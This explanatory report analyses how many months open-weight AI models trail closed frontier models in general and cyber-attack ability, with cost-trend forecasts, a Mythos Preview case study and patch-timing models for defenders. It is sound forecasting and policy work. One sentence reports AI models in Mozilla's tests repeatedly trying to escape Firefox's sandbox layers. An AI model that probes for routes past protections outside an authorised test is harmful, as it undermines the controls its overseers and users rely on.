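Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each unfinished wait for as long as it has lasted:

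- All five levels waited at least three months. Open models matched one of them at that point, so 4/5 remained.
- Four levels waited at least four months, and open models matched one, so 3/4 of those remained.
- Only C and D have waited at least five months so far. Open models matched C, so 1/2 remained.

Multiplying the fractions gives the share of levels still unmatched, which is 80% after three months, 60% after four and 30% after five. The median wait is therefore five months, compared with four when only finished waits are counted.

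Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate has this weakness because it averaged only over scores that open models had already reached. Its 2026 estimate is better in this respect because it includes the days when no new open model came out. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch looked up how long ago the best closed models had been at the level of that day's best open model, then averaged the results. AISI warned about the same problem in July 2026, saying its own lag figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April.

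### General ability

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers models released since January 2023. It found an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch summarised this as about three months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on its release in July 2024, and no closed model surpassed it until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind, which suggests how much the estimated lag depends on the index and the matching rule.

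Epoch's May 2026 estimate of four months, up from three, is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval and Epoch had changed its method. The gap looks larger when measured in points. The best open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

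American government testers found a longer lag for a slightly later model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI's method, item response theory, comes from the analysis of school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))).

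In CAISI's method, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For the general comparison, these came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because the fit accounts for differences in test difficulty. But the method reduces each model to a single number, which poorly describes a model that is better at some kinds of task than others.

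### Cyber ability

AISI bases its cyber estimates on two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit technical people with little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compares average success rates. At every grade, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

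The longer test is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading cyber model even when new, so V4-Pro's lag was more than seven months. AISI gives these simulations less weight than the short tasks because it has few of them. Stalled attempts are also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be bad at carrying out a long plan.

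In July 2026, AISI combined both kinds of test and estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

Kimi K3 came out later that month and got further into the network. UK AISI and CAISI reported that it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In December, AISI said that the gap had "broadly held". On three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

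Other testers have reached similar figures. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's separate cyber index in October 2026, had reached a level that closed models reached six to seven months before. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) finds that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete, working attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could. This finding compares the kinds of things the models can do, so GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview on it without being quite as good.

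### Why the same model gets different lags

Much of the disagreement remains even when several groups test the same model, as the table shows for two models. The lags in the first row come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies the usual matching method to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI's figure for V4-Pro comes from Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

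| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | No figure | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months | Nearly 7 months |

Open models tend to do worse on private tests. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. GLM-5.2's scores fit that explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench may also be harder, which could explain part of the wider gap. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between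 Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, and CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

The lag does not show up on easy tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above Opus 4.8. It also scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but every model CAISI tested scored at least 97% on those. An index that includes many such tests will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

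The lag also depends on the skill. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, so the open model had no lag. On ExploitBench, the test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Both sets of figures are from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

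The prompts and software used to test a model can also affect its score. CAISI ran most of its agent tests with the same simple program for every model, and thinks its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' because of its prompts, software and token limits. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who spends weeks adapting an open model to one kind of target may therefore find that it lags less than these tests suggest.

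Counting from the day a capability first existed, even in an unreleased model, would instead lengthen these lags. All of them start when the public, or at least an outside tester, could use the closed model, and Raschka and Epoch both note that the leading companies may have had stronger models earlier. The extra months would help defenders only if the developer told them what it had.

### When frontier performance fits a gaming card

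Kimi K3.1 Pro, like its predecessor, is far too big for a home computer. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it has 3 trillion parameters. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 64 billion parameters at half a byte each, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The best open models of any size were then about three months behind the frontier on average, so a capability already available in an open model could take up to nine more months to run on a home computer.

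Epoch's May 2026 scores allow a rough check on a newer model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and would fit on a gaming graphics card after compression, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored slightly higher, 147.3, ten months earlier, so the lag was at least ten months. The Qwen score is for the version that Alibaba runs on its own machines, and compression might lower it slightly.

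Both results concern general benchmarks, where small models do relatively well. No comparable figure exists for long cyberattacks. If small models are as brittle on long tasks as Epoch suspects, the lag for such attacks would be longer than a year. Most attackers can rent a bigger machine, so the date when a capable open-weight model is published usually matters more to them than the date when one can run on a home computer.

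### What determines the lag

#### Computing power

Developers of open models have far less of it. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 7 × 10²⁵, eleven times as many. (Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.)

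The gap has closed completely once, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B equalled the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used more computing power to train Llama (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations) than Anthropic used to train Claude (2.7 × 10²⁵).

A shortage of computing power should cause a much longer lag than the one observed. Epoch's older estimate is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, making up an elevenfold disadvantage in compute would take more than two years. At the rate measured for 2023 to 2025, a factor of 16 a year, it would take about ten months. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Followers must therefore have advantages that leaders do not, unless benchmark scores overstate the capabilities of followers' models.

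#### Shared research and copied outputs

One advantage later developers have is knowing what works. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, 130 days later. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* attributes R1 to a Chinese laboratory switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, and Kimi K3 to steady work on known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers that publish their methods along with their weights also save later developers some failed experiments.

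Followers can also distill closed models, which gives them worked solutions to hard problems that their own models cannot yet solve. Distillation requires access to the closed model, so it can begin only once customers can use that model. A company that keeps a model to itself therefore delays copying as well as misuse. None of the lag measurements separates the effect of distillation from that of shared research, so it is hard to say how much longer the lag would be if closed developers prevented distillation.

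#### Targeted training

A developer can catch up on a particular skill by giving an existing model more post-training. This stage comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it is where models learn to carry out long tasks by trial and error. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is Kimi K3 with more post-training. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, and three months later K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

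GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test, and Z.ai reports a score of 54% for its successor, GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3 from the same base model but trained it in longer and more varied environments, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. The two testers may have used different settings, but a gain that large within a few months means that the lag on a single dangerous skill can shrink faster than the lag measured by a general index. The lag depends partly on what the developer decides to train for. Developers can also choose to lengthen it, as Moonshot did when it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the model.

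#### The decision to publish

Part of the lag comes from developers waiting to publish their models' weights. Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its choice to hold back the weights accounts for twelve of the model's 64 days of lag. Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a short time.

Developers of open-weight models can stop releasing weights. Meta made the best open-weight model of mid-2024, but Epoch lists its Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through an interface. The lag would grow if the leading Chinese companies did the same. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. Without the Chinese models, the lag on that index would probably have been closer to six months than three.

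### Is the lag shrinking?

Open-weight models' lag in general ability was longer before early 2025 and has been roughly stable since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. But the index it uses may give a lot of weight to coding, where open models have improved most. Doubleword's *Prediction* tracked 18 benchmarks from the company behind that index and found that the coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout.

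Comparisons across several years are unreliable because the tests have had to change. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* points out that in mid-2023 four benchmarks, most of them short questions, were enough to define the state of the art. Nearly all current models would get top marks on them. A ten-month lag on those questions measures something different from a five-month lag on day-long programming tasks.

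In cyber, the lag shrank from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months by July 2026, and it has changed little since. A sensible central estimate for a new cyber capability is about six months, because Epoch's index gives six to seven, AISI's latest comparison gives five, and a capability that arrives just too late for one open release won't appear in open models until the next. For long attacks on whole networks, the lag may be eight months or more. Even when the lag is constant, open models are improving as quickly as closed ones.

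In 2024, a common estimate was that open models were about a year behind. That was fair for the recent past, since DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to match GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 took nearly ten months to match Claude 3 Opus. But it was too long for 2025 and 2026, when the general lag was about four to six months. Even CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro is well short of a year. The estimate was most accurate for cyber capabilities, where AISI's range for 2025 reached ten months, and for models that fit on a home computer. Still, anyone who had planned in 2024 for a year's warning of each new cyber capability would have had only about six months by mid-2026.

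Forecasts that the gap would close have been no more accurate. Doubleword predicted in a title that there would be a frontier open-source model on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was three months behind the frontier.

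## Combining cost and lag into a dated forecast

A dated forecast starts from the day a closed model first showed the capability. To that date the forecaster adds the wait until an open-weight model matches it and, if necessary, the wait until it becomes cheap enough. Let *T* be the date of first appearance, *L* the open-weight lag, *C* the cost per solved task and *P* the price ceiling. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches the ceiling after

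*W* = ln(*C*/*P*) / ln(*r*) years.

If the task already costs less than the ceiling, *W* is zero.

### When to add the two waits

Whether to add *L* and *W* depends on which model's cost goes into the formula. If *C* is the cost with the first open-weight model that has the capability, the price starts falling from *C* when that model comes out, so the capability becomes cheap and open at *T* + *L* + *W*. For example, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If the ceiling is $100 and costs fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, *W* is 11 to 17 months. Z.ai planned to publish the weights in late August 2026, so the cost per attack would reach $100 between July 2027 and February 2028.

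If *C* is instead the cost with the first closed model, the price falls while open models catch up. The two waits overlap, so the date is *T* plus the longer one. Say a task costs $2,000 when a closed model first completes it, the ceiling is $200, the cost falls tenfold a year and the lag is six months. The price should be about $630 when an open model can first do the task, and it reaches $200 six months later, for a total wait of a year. Adding the lag to the full cost wait would give 18 months, which wrongly assumes that the price doesn't fall during the first six.

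This shortcut assumes that the open model's price follows the same falling curve as other models' prices. Once the model is released, the forecast should use its actual price instead.

Taking the longer of two uncertain waits also makes the forecast date later. If two independent waits each have an even chance of ending within six months, there is only a 25% chance that both will have ended by then. The median date is when each has a 71% chance of having ended. The easiest way to account for this is to simulate it by drawing a lag and a cost path at random, keeping the later date, and repeating this a few thousand times. Real waits are not fully independent, because one cheap open release can end both at once, which makes the date earlier than it would be if they were independent.

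### A hindcast from Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In AISI's internal cyber tests, open models from the first nine months of that year had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. A forecaster who expected that lag to continue would have predicted that an open model would match Opus 4.5 in cyber between May and September 2026.

AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks after about five months, and that GLM-5.2 matched it on the simulated network "The Last Ones" after just under seven. The prediction was therefore a month too late for short tasks and correct for the network.

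The same test is possible for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks in June. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, averaged 17 steps when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

| Closed model | Test | Predicted match | Open model that matched | Lag |
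|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | May to September 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April | 5 months |
| Opus 4.5 | "The Last Ones" | May to September 2026 | GLM-5.2, June | Just under 7 months |
| Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | August to December 2026 | GLM-5.2, June | 4 months |
| Opus 4.6 | "The Last Ones" | August to December 2026 | Kimi K3, July | 5 to 6 months |

Three of the four matches came earlier than predicted and none came later, so the 2025 lag was already out of date. The four are not independent, since GLM-5.2 accounts for two of them. The recorded dates may also be slightly too late, because AISI tested only the open models it thought most likely to lead, and an untested model may have matched earlier.

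Nobody outside AISI could have made this forecast in November 2025, because AISI did not publish its 6-to-10-month figure until July 2026. The public alternative was Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability, 3.5 months with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. A forecast based on that interval would have put the match between late December 2025 and early May 2026, a range that includes the match on short tasks but not the one on the network.

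### Why a change of supplier is not a trend

The table compares AISI's costs per solved task with a forecast that anyone could have made from Appenzeller's 2024 estimate of a tenfold fall each year.

| Models compared | Time between releases | Closed model's cost | Forecast | Open model's cost | Fall, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4 months | $15.17 | $7.04 | $6.12 | 15-fold |
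| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | $12.50 | $4.79 | $0.28 | 9,000-fold |

The forecaster annualises a fall in cost by raising the ratio of the two costs to the power of 12 divided by the number of months between them. For GLM-5.2 that is (15.17/6.12)³, or about 15. Over such short intervals, the result is very sensitive to how the number of months is rounded. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives the GLM-5.2 interval as 4.3 months rather than 4, which lowers the 15 to 13. For V4-Pro, the annual fall would be 25,000-fold with an interval of 4.5 months and 4,000-fold with 5.5 months.

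The 9,000-fold figure would still be flawed with precise dates, because it is calculated as if the difference between two companies' prices had built up steadily over five months and would do so again over the next five. A customer who moves from Anthropic to DeepSeek makes that saving only once. If the cost fell 9,000-fold a year, a task that cost $0.28 in April 2026 would cost about 0.003 cents a year later, compared with about three cents if the cost fell tenfold.

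A forecaster can separate the step from the trend by dividing out the fall in cost expected from time alone. At tenfold a year, cost falls by a factor of 2.6 in five months. Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro differ in cost by a factor of 45, so the change of supplier accounts for the remaining factor of 17. For GLM-5.2, the trend accounts for nearly all of the difference and leaves a step of 15%.

Steps in cost can also go upward. GLM-5.2 came out two months after V4-Pro and got further into AISI's simulated network, but a full run cost $46 instead of $1.19, so an attacker who needed the better model had to pay 39 times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in between. Willison reports that its price per token was half that of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model that Moonshot considers roughly its equal. Because the steps vary so much, the forecast should treat the possibility of a very cheap supplier as a one-off factor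 with a wide range, without changing *r*.

AISI's figures use the prices developers advertise for their own services, so an attacker who runs the model privately may pay considerably more than $0.28.

### Error bars on a tenfold fall

The error formula for a random walk gives a rough idea of how far a tenfold trend could go wrong. A tenfold yearly fall means a *μ* of 2.3. The straight line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across technologies then gives a yearly shock *K* of 1.77. With five yearly changes on record and a forecast one year ahead, the standard deviation of the logarithmic error is

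1.77 × √(1 + 1/5) = 1.94,

and exp(1.94) is about 7. If the forecast is $1, the one-sigma range therefore runs from about 14 cents to $7, and the true cost has nearly a one-in-three chance of being outside it.

Any AI series has at most about five yearly changes, because the price record for GPT-3's level of ability begins in November 2021. Having only two would raise the factor from 7 to about 9, a fairly small difference, because most of the error comes from next year's shock and not from the slope. Estimating *K* from the same five changes would have a larger effect, because it doubles the expected squared error and so raises the factor from 7 to more than 15.

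All of these numbers are extrapolations well beyond the technologies Farmer and Lafond tested, since a tenfold annual fall in cost is nearly three times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the fall in DNA sequencing costs. Their alternative curve gives a *K* of 0.92 and a one-year factor of 2.75 instead of 7. There are no data on costs falling that fast to show which curve is more accurate.

Dividing the logarithmic error by *μ* converts it into time. The error is about ten months with the larger *K* and about five with the smaller one. A forecast that a cost will fall tenfold in 12 months therefore has a one-sigma range of 2 to 22 months with the larger *K*, or 7 to 17 with the smaller. This error is irrelevant if a capability's cost is already below the price ceiling, but if the cost starts far above it, the error can easily exceed the few months of uncertainty in the open-weight lag.

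AISI's prices show that even the wide error bars can be too narrow. Over five months, the larger *K* gives a 95% range of about a factor of 10 on either side of the forecast, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's cost was one-seventeenth of the forecast. The formula describes the usual fluctuations in one technology's cost and doesn't account for a supplier that charges a small fraction of what its rivals do.

### Mythos Preview and the old trend

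Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under Project Glasswing.

A forecast for "the Mythos Preview level" has to specify which version it means, because AISI tested two. The first completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The organisations in Project Glasswing had the newer, stronger version, so it is the natural target for a forecast. Its success rate on "The Last Ones" happens to equal the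 12 in 20 used in the earlier sample forecasting question.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fits a straight line to the frontier since early 2025. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people who had called the two models equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker version of Mythos Preview, or using tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

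The jump was mainly in exploiting known flaws, and the evidence on finding new ones is less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. April 2026 is therefore a good date for when the ability to build attacks first appeared, but probably too late for the ability to find flaws.

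### When would open models reach that level?

After a jump like this, the forecaster has to decide whether open models will jump as well. If they do, and the lag stays at the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated in July 2026, they should reach the Mythos Preview level between August and November 2026. If they keep to their old pace instead, they will take longer. The old trend would have reached this level in November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview, and adding the same lag gives a date between March and June 2027. Epoch's interval for the size of the jump widens that range to between November 2026 and December 2027. In July, a forecaster who could not choose between the two assumptions might reasonably have given a range of August 2026 to June 2027.

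If the ceiling is $200 per completed attack, cost adds no delay to the forecast. At a 60% success rate, that ceiling allows $120 per attempt, and a full run on "The Last Ones" already cost less than that with Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 did not reach the level in July, because it succeeded in one of ten attempts, which was worse than even the weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The lag is harder to estimate for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers put it in the same class as Mythos, which would make the lag less than five months. Anthropic knows its own model best, but it also competes with Z.ai, and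 "Mythos-class" is less precise than a matched score. KrASIA reports that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations, the skills that set Mythos Preview apart. Epoch's index also placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, which, counting back from late August, puts it at their level before Mythos Preview was announced.

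The best evidence for a match is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, just under seven months after Anthropic's announcement. In AISI's tests, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Epoch describes as modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. Open models had therefore very probably reached the Mythos Preview level by early November. This inference relies on a comparison with a different model on different networks, and it does not cover the ability to write exploits for software such as Chrome, a task on which Kimi K3 had been far behind.

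November is at the late end of the range if the lag stays constant, and four months before the earliest date if open models keep improving at their old pace. Open models evidently also improve in jumps, as GLM-5.3 did on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had some successes by the summer. Irregular adds that the best closed models still succeed far more reliably, so the lag is longer for any forecast that requires a high success rate.

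For a capability that closed models already have, keeping the lag constant in months therefore seems better than assuming that open models will stay on their old trend. That conclusion rests largely on one jump, and it also depends on developers' choices, which trend lines don't include. If Moonshot had not weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, the match might have been closer or more complete. Another developer might weaken its model's hacking ability more than Moonshot did, or not at all.

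The Mythos Preview level has probably not reached home computers yet. Models that fit on one gaming card lag by ten months to a year, which suggests they will reach that level between February and April 2027, or later if small models do worse on long attacks than on general tests.

### Capabilities that no model has yet

The forecast above started from a known date of first appearance, which a forecaster at the start of 2026 would also have had to predict. Epoch's trend line would have put first appearance in November 2026. Adding the lag of 6 to 10 months from AISI's 2025 tests would have given a date for open models between May and September 2027. Open models reached that level in November 2026, at least six months before the start of that range.

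The actual lag of about seven months was within the expected range, so the error came from the jump at the frontier, which made every later date earlier too. A forecast for a capability that nobody has demonstrated should therefore allow for the frontier reaching it early, by at least the seven months of the latest jump and possibly by the 13 months at the top of Epoch's interval. The trend line covers too short a period to show how often such jumps occur. Moving the whole forecast seven months earlier would also be a mistake, because it would assume another jump of the same size.

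### Starting from training cost instead

A November 2025 forecast instead estimates when various organisations could afford to train their own "AI biologist", a model that can give expert advice across the sciences. The test is whether anyone can distinguish the model's scientific papers from a human expert's.

The compute requirement comes from a 2023 estimate by Barnett and Besiroglu, which is based on how much text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a human's. The problem resembles detecting a biased coin. About ten tosses are enough to detect the bias in a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but a coin that lands heads 51% of the time takes thousands. As a model gets better at predicting human text, a judge needs longer samples of its writing. The model passes when the required sample is longer than a scientific paper. Extrapolating from how prediction improves with compute,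 Barnett and Besiroglu estimate that this requires about 10³⁵ operations, roughly ten billion times what GPT-4 needed.

The forecast then assumes that better chips and algorithms together triple the effective compute per dollar each year. It caps the total gain at 250-fold from chips and 10,000-fold from algorithms. It concludes that a leading company could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and that the cost would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. In an accompanying scenario, a start-up that has raised $110 million trains such a model in 2035.

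These dates are consistent with one another. If the cost is $110 million in 2035 and falls threefold a year, it is about $9 billion in 2031 and $4 million in 2038. But the dates do not follow from a requirement of 10³⁵ operations. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and a training run ten billion times as large would cost 10¹⁸ dollars at the same price per operation. Even the maximum gain of 2.5 million-fold would only reduce that to $400 billion. To cost $9 billion in 2031, the run would have to be more than 10,000 times smaller. That may well be realistic, since 10³⁵ is an upper bound in the forecast and better algorithms are expected to need far less. However, each tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by about two years, so the guess about how much compute is needed matters much more than the trend in its price.

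The test is also stricter than misuse requires, because a model can help somebody troubleshoot laboratory work without being able to write a paper that passes for an expert's.

The two methods differ most in who has to pay for training. If a leading company trains an AI biologist in 2031 and the open-weight lag is still about six months, anyone can download a comparable model by 2032. The training-cost method puts wide access six or seven years later, when a small organisation can afford to train its own. Training cost is therefore the better guide only if every developer with the capability keeps its weights private and secure. Even then, the wait could be shorter than forecast. Between 2023 and 2025, the training cost for developers catching up fell about 22-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. At that rate, it would fall from $9 billion to $5 million in less than two and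 a half years.

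## Cyber: whether defenders can finish before attackers have the same tools

Defenders who get a dangerous new model first have until attackers get an equally capable one to find the flaws in their software, write fixes, and install them on every machine that runs the software. The defenders who got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had a head start of five to seven months, depending on whether GLM-5.3 in late August or Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November counts as the first open-weight model to match it.

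A well-staffed software maker can now find and fix a flaw within weeks. Installing the fix takes anywhere from a day to more than a year, so this delay largely determines which systems are safe in time.

### A browser and a factory controller

Suppose the maker of a web browser and the maker of an industrial controller both get the model on 7 April, and each needs eight weeks to find and fix a serious flaw. Both fixes are ready at the start of June.

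The browser downloads updates in the background and installs them when the user restarts it. If the next release is three weeks away and most people restart within another week, nearly all users have the fix by the end of June, two months before GLM-5.3 and four before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Factories install updates on their controllers only during yearly maintenance. If maintenance dates fall evenly through the year, a twelfth of the controllers get the fix each month. About a quarter have the fix when GLM-5.3 comes out, and 42% have it when Kimi K3.1 Pro does. The last controllers get it in June 2027.

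In general, if the head start is *L* months, finding and fixing takes *F* months, and owners install updates every *I* months, the share of machines that are safe in time is

(*L* − *F*) / *I*,

up to a maximum of 100%. With *L* = 7, *F* = 2 and *I* = 12, this gives the 42% above. Halving the time to find and fix would raise the share only to 50%, while halving the maintenance interval would raise it to 83%. With yearly maintenance, every controller would be safe in time only if the head start lasted 14 months, longer than any recent estimate of the open-weight lag in cyber.

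### What early access did for Firefox

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used its head start well. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Its monthly average in 2025 was 21.5 (Security Boulevard, *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*, 2026).

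Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 bugs in an initial evaluation, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other AI models and older methods. The outside reports and older methods therefore account for about 78 bugs, still more than three times the 2025 average, though some of the outsiders may have used AI too.

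Mozilla's results also depended on its preparation and staff. Since February, it had been building software that runs AI models over its code, tests each suspected bug and discards duplicates. Mozilla started with Claude Opus 4.6, so the software was already in place when Mythos Preview arrived. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort. An organisation with the same model but without that preparation or staff would have fixed far fewer bugs.

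The bug count also overstates how exposed Firefox was. Mozilla doesn't check whether an attacker could use each bug, and an attacker usually needs to combine several to get through the browser's layers of protection. In Mozilla's logs, the models repeatedly tried to escape those layers by a route that an earlier design change had closed.

Until Mythos Preview, finding software flaws was easier for AI models than exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. When the researchers asked the model to exploit these flaws, it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only because the test setup left out some of the browser's protections. The researchers concluded that defenders had the advantage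 for the time being, but doubted it would last.

### Who else got a head start

Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious.

In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), most members supply software or infrastructure that many others depend on, and a major attack on a typical member could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need similar tools, and the roughly 200 members are at most 0.1% of that number.

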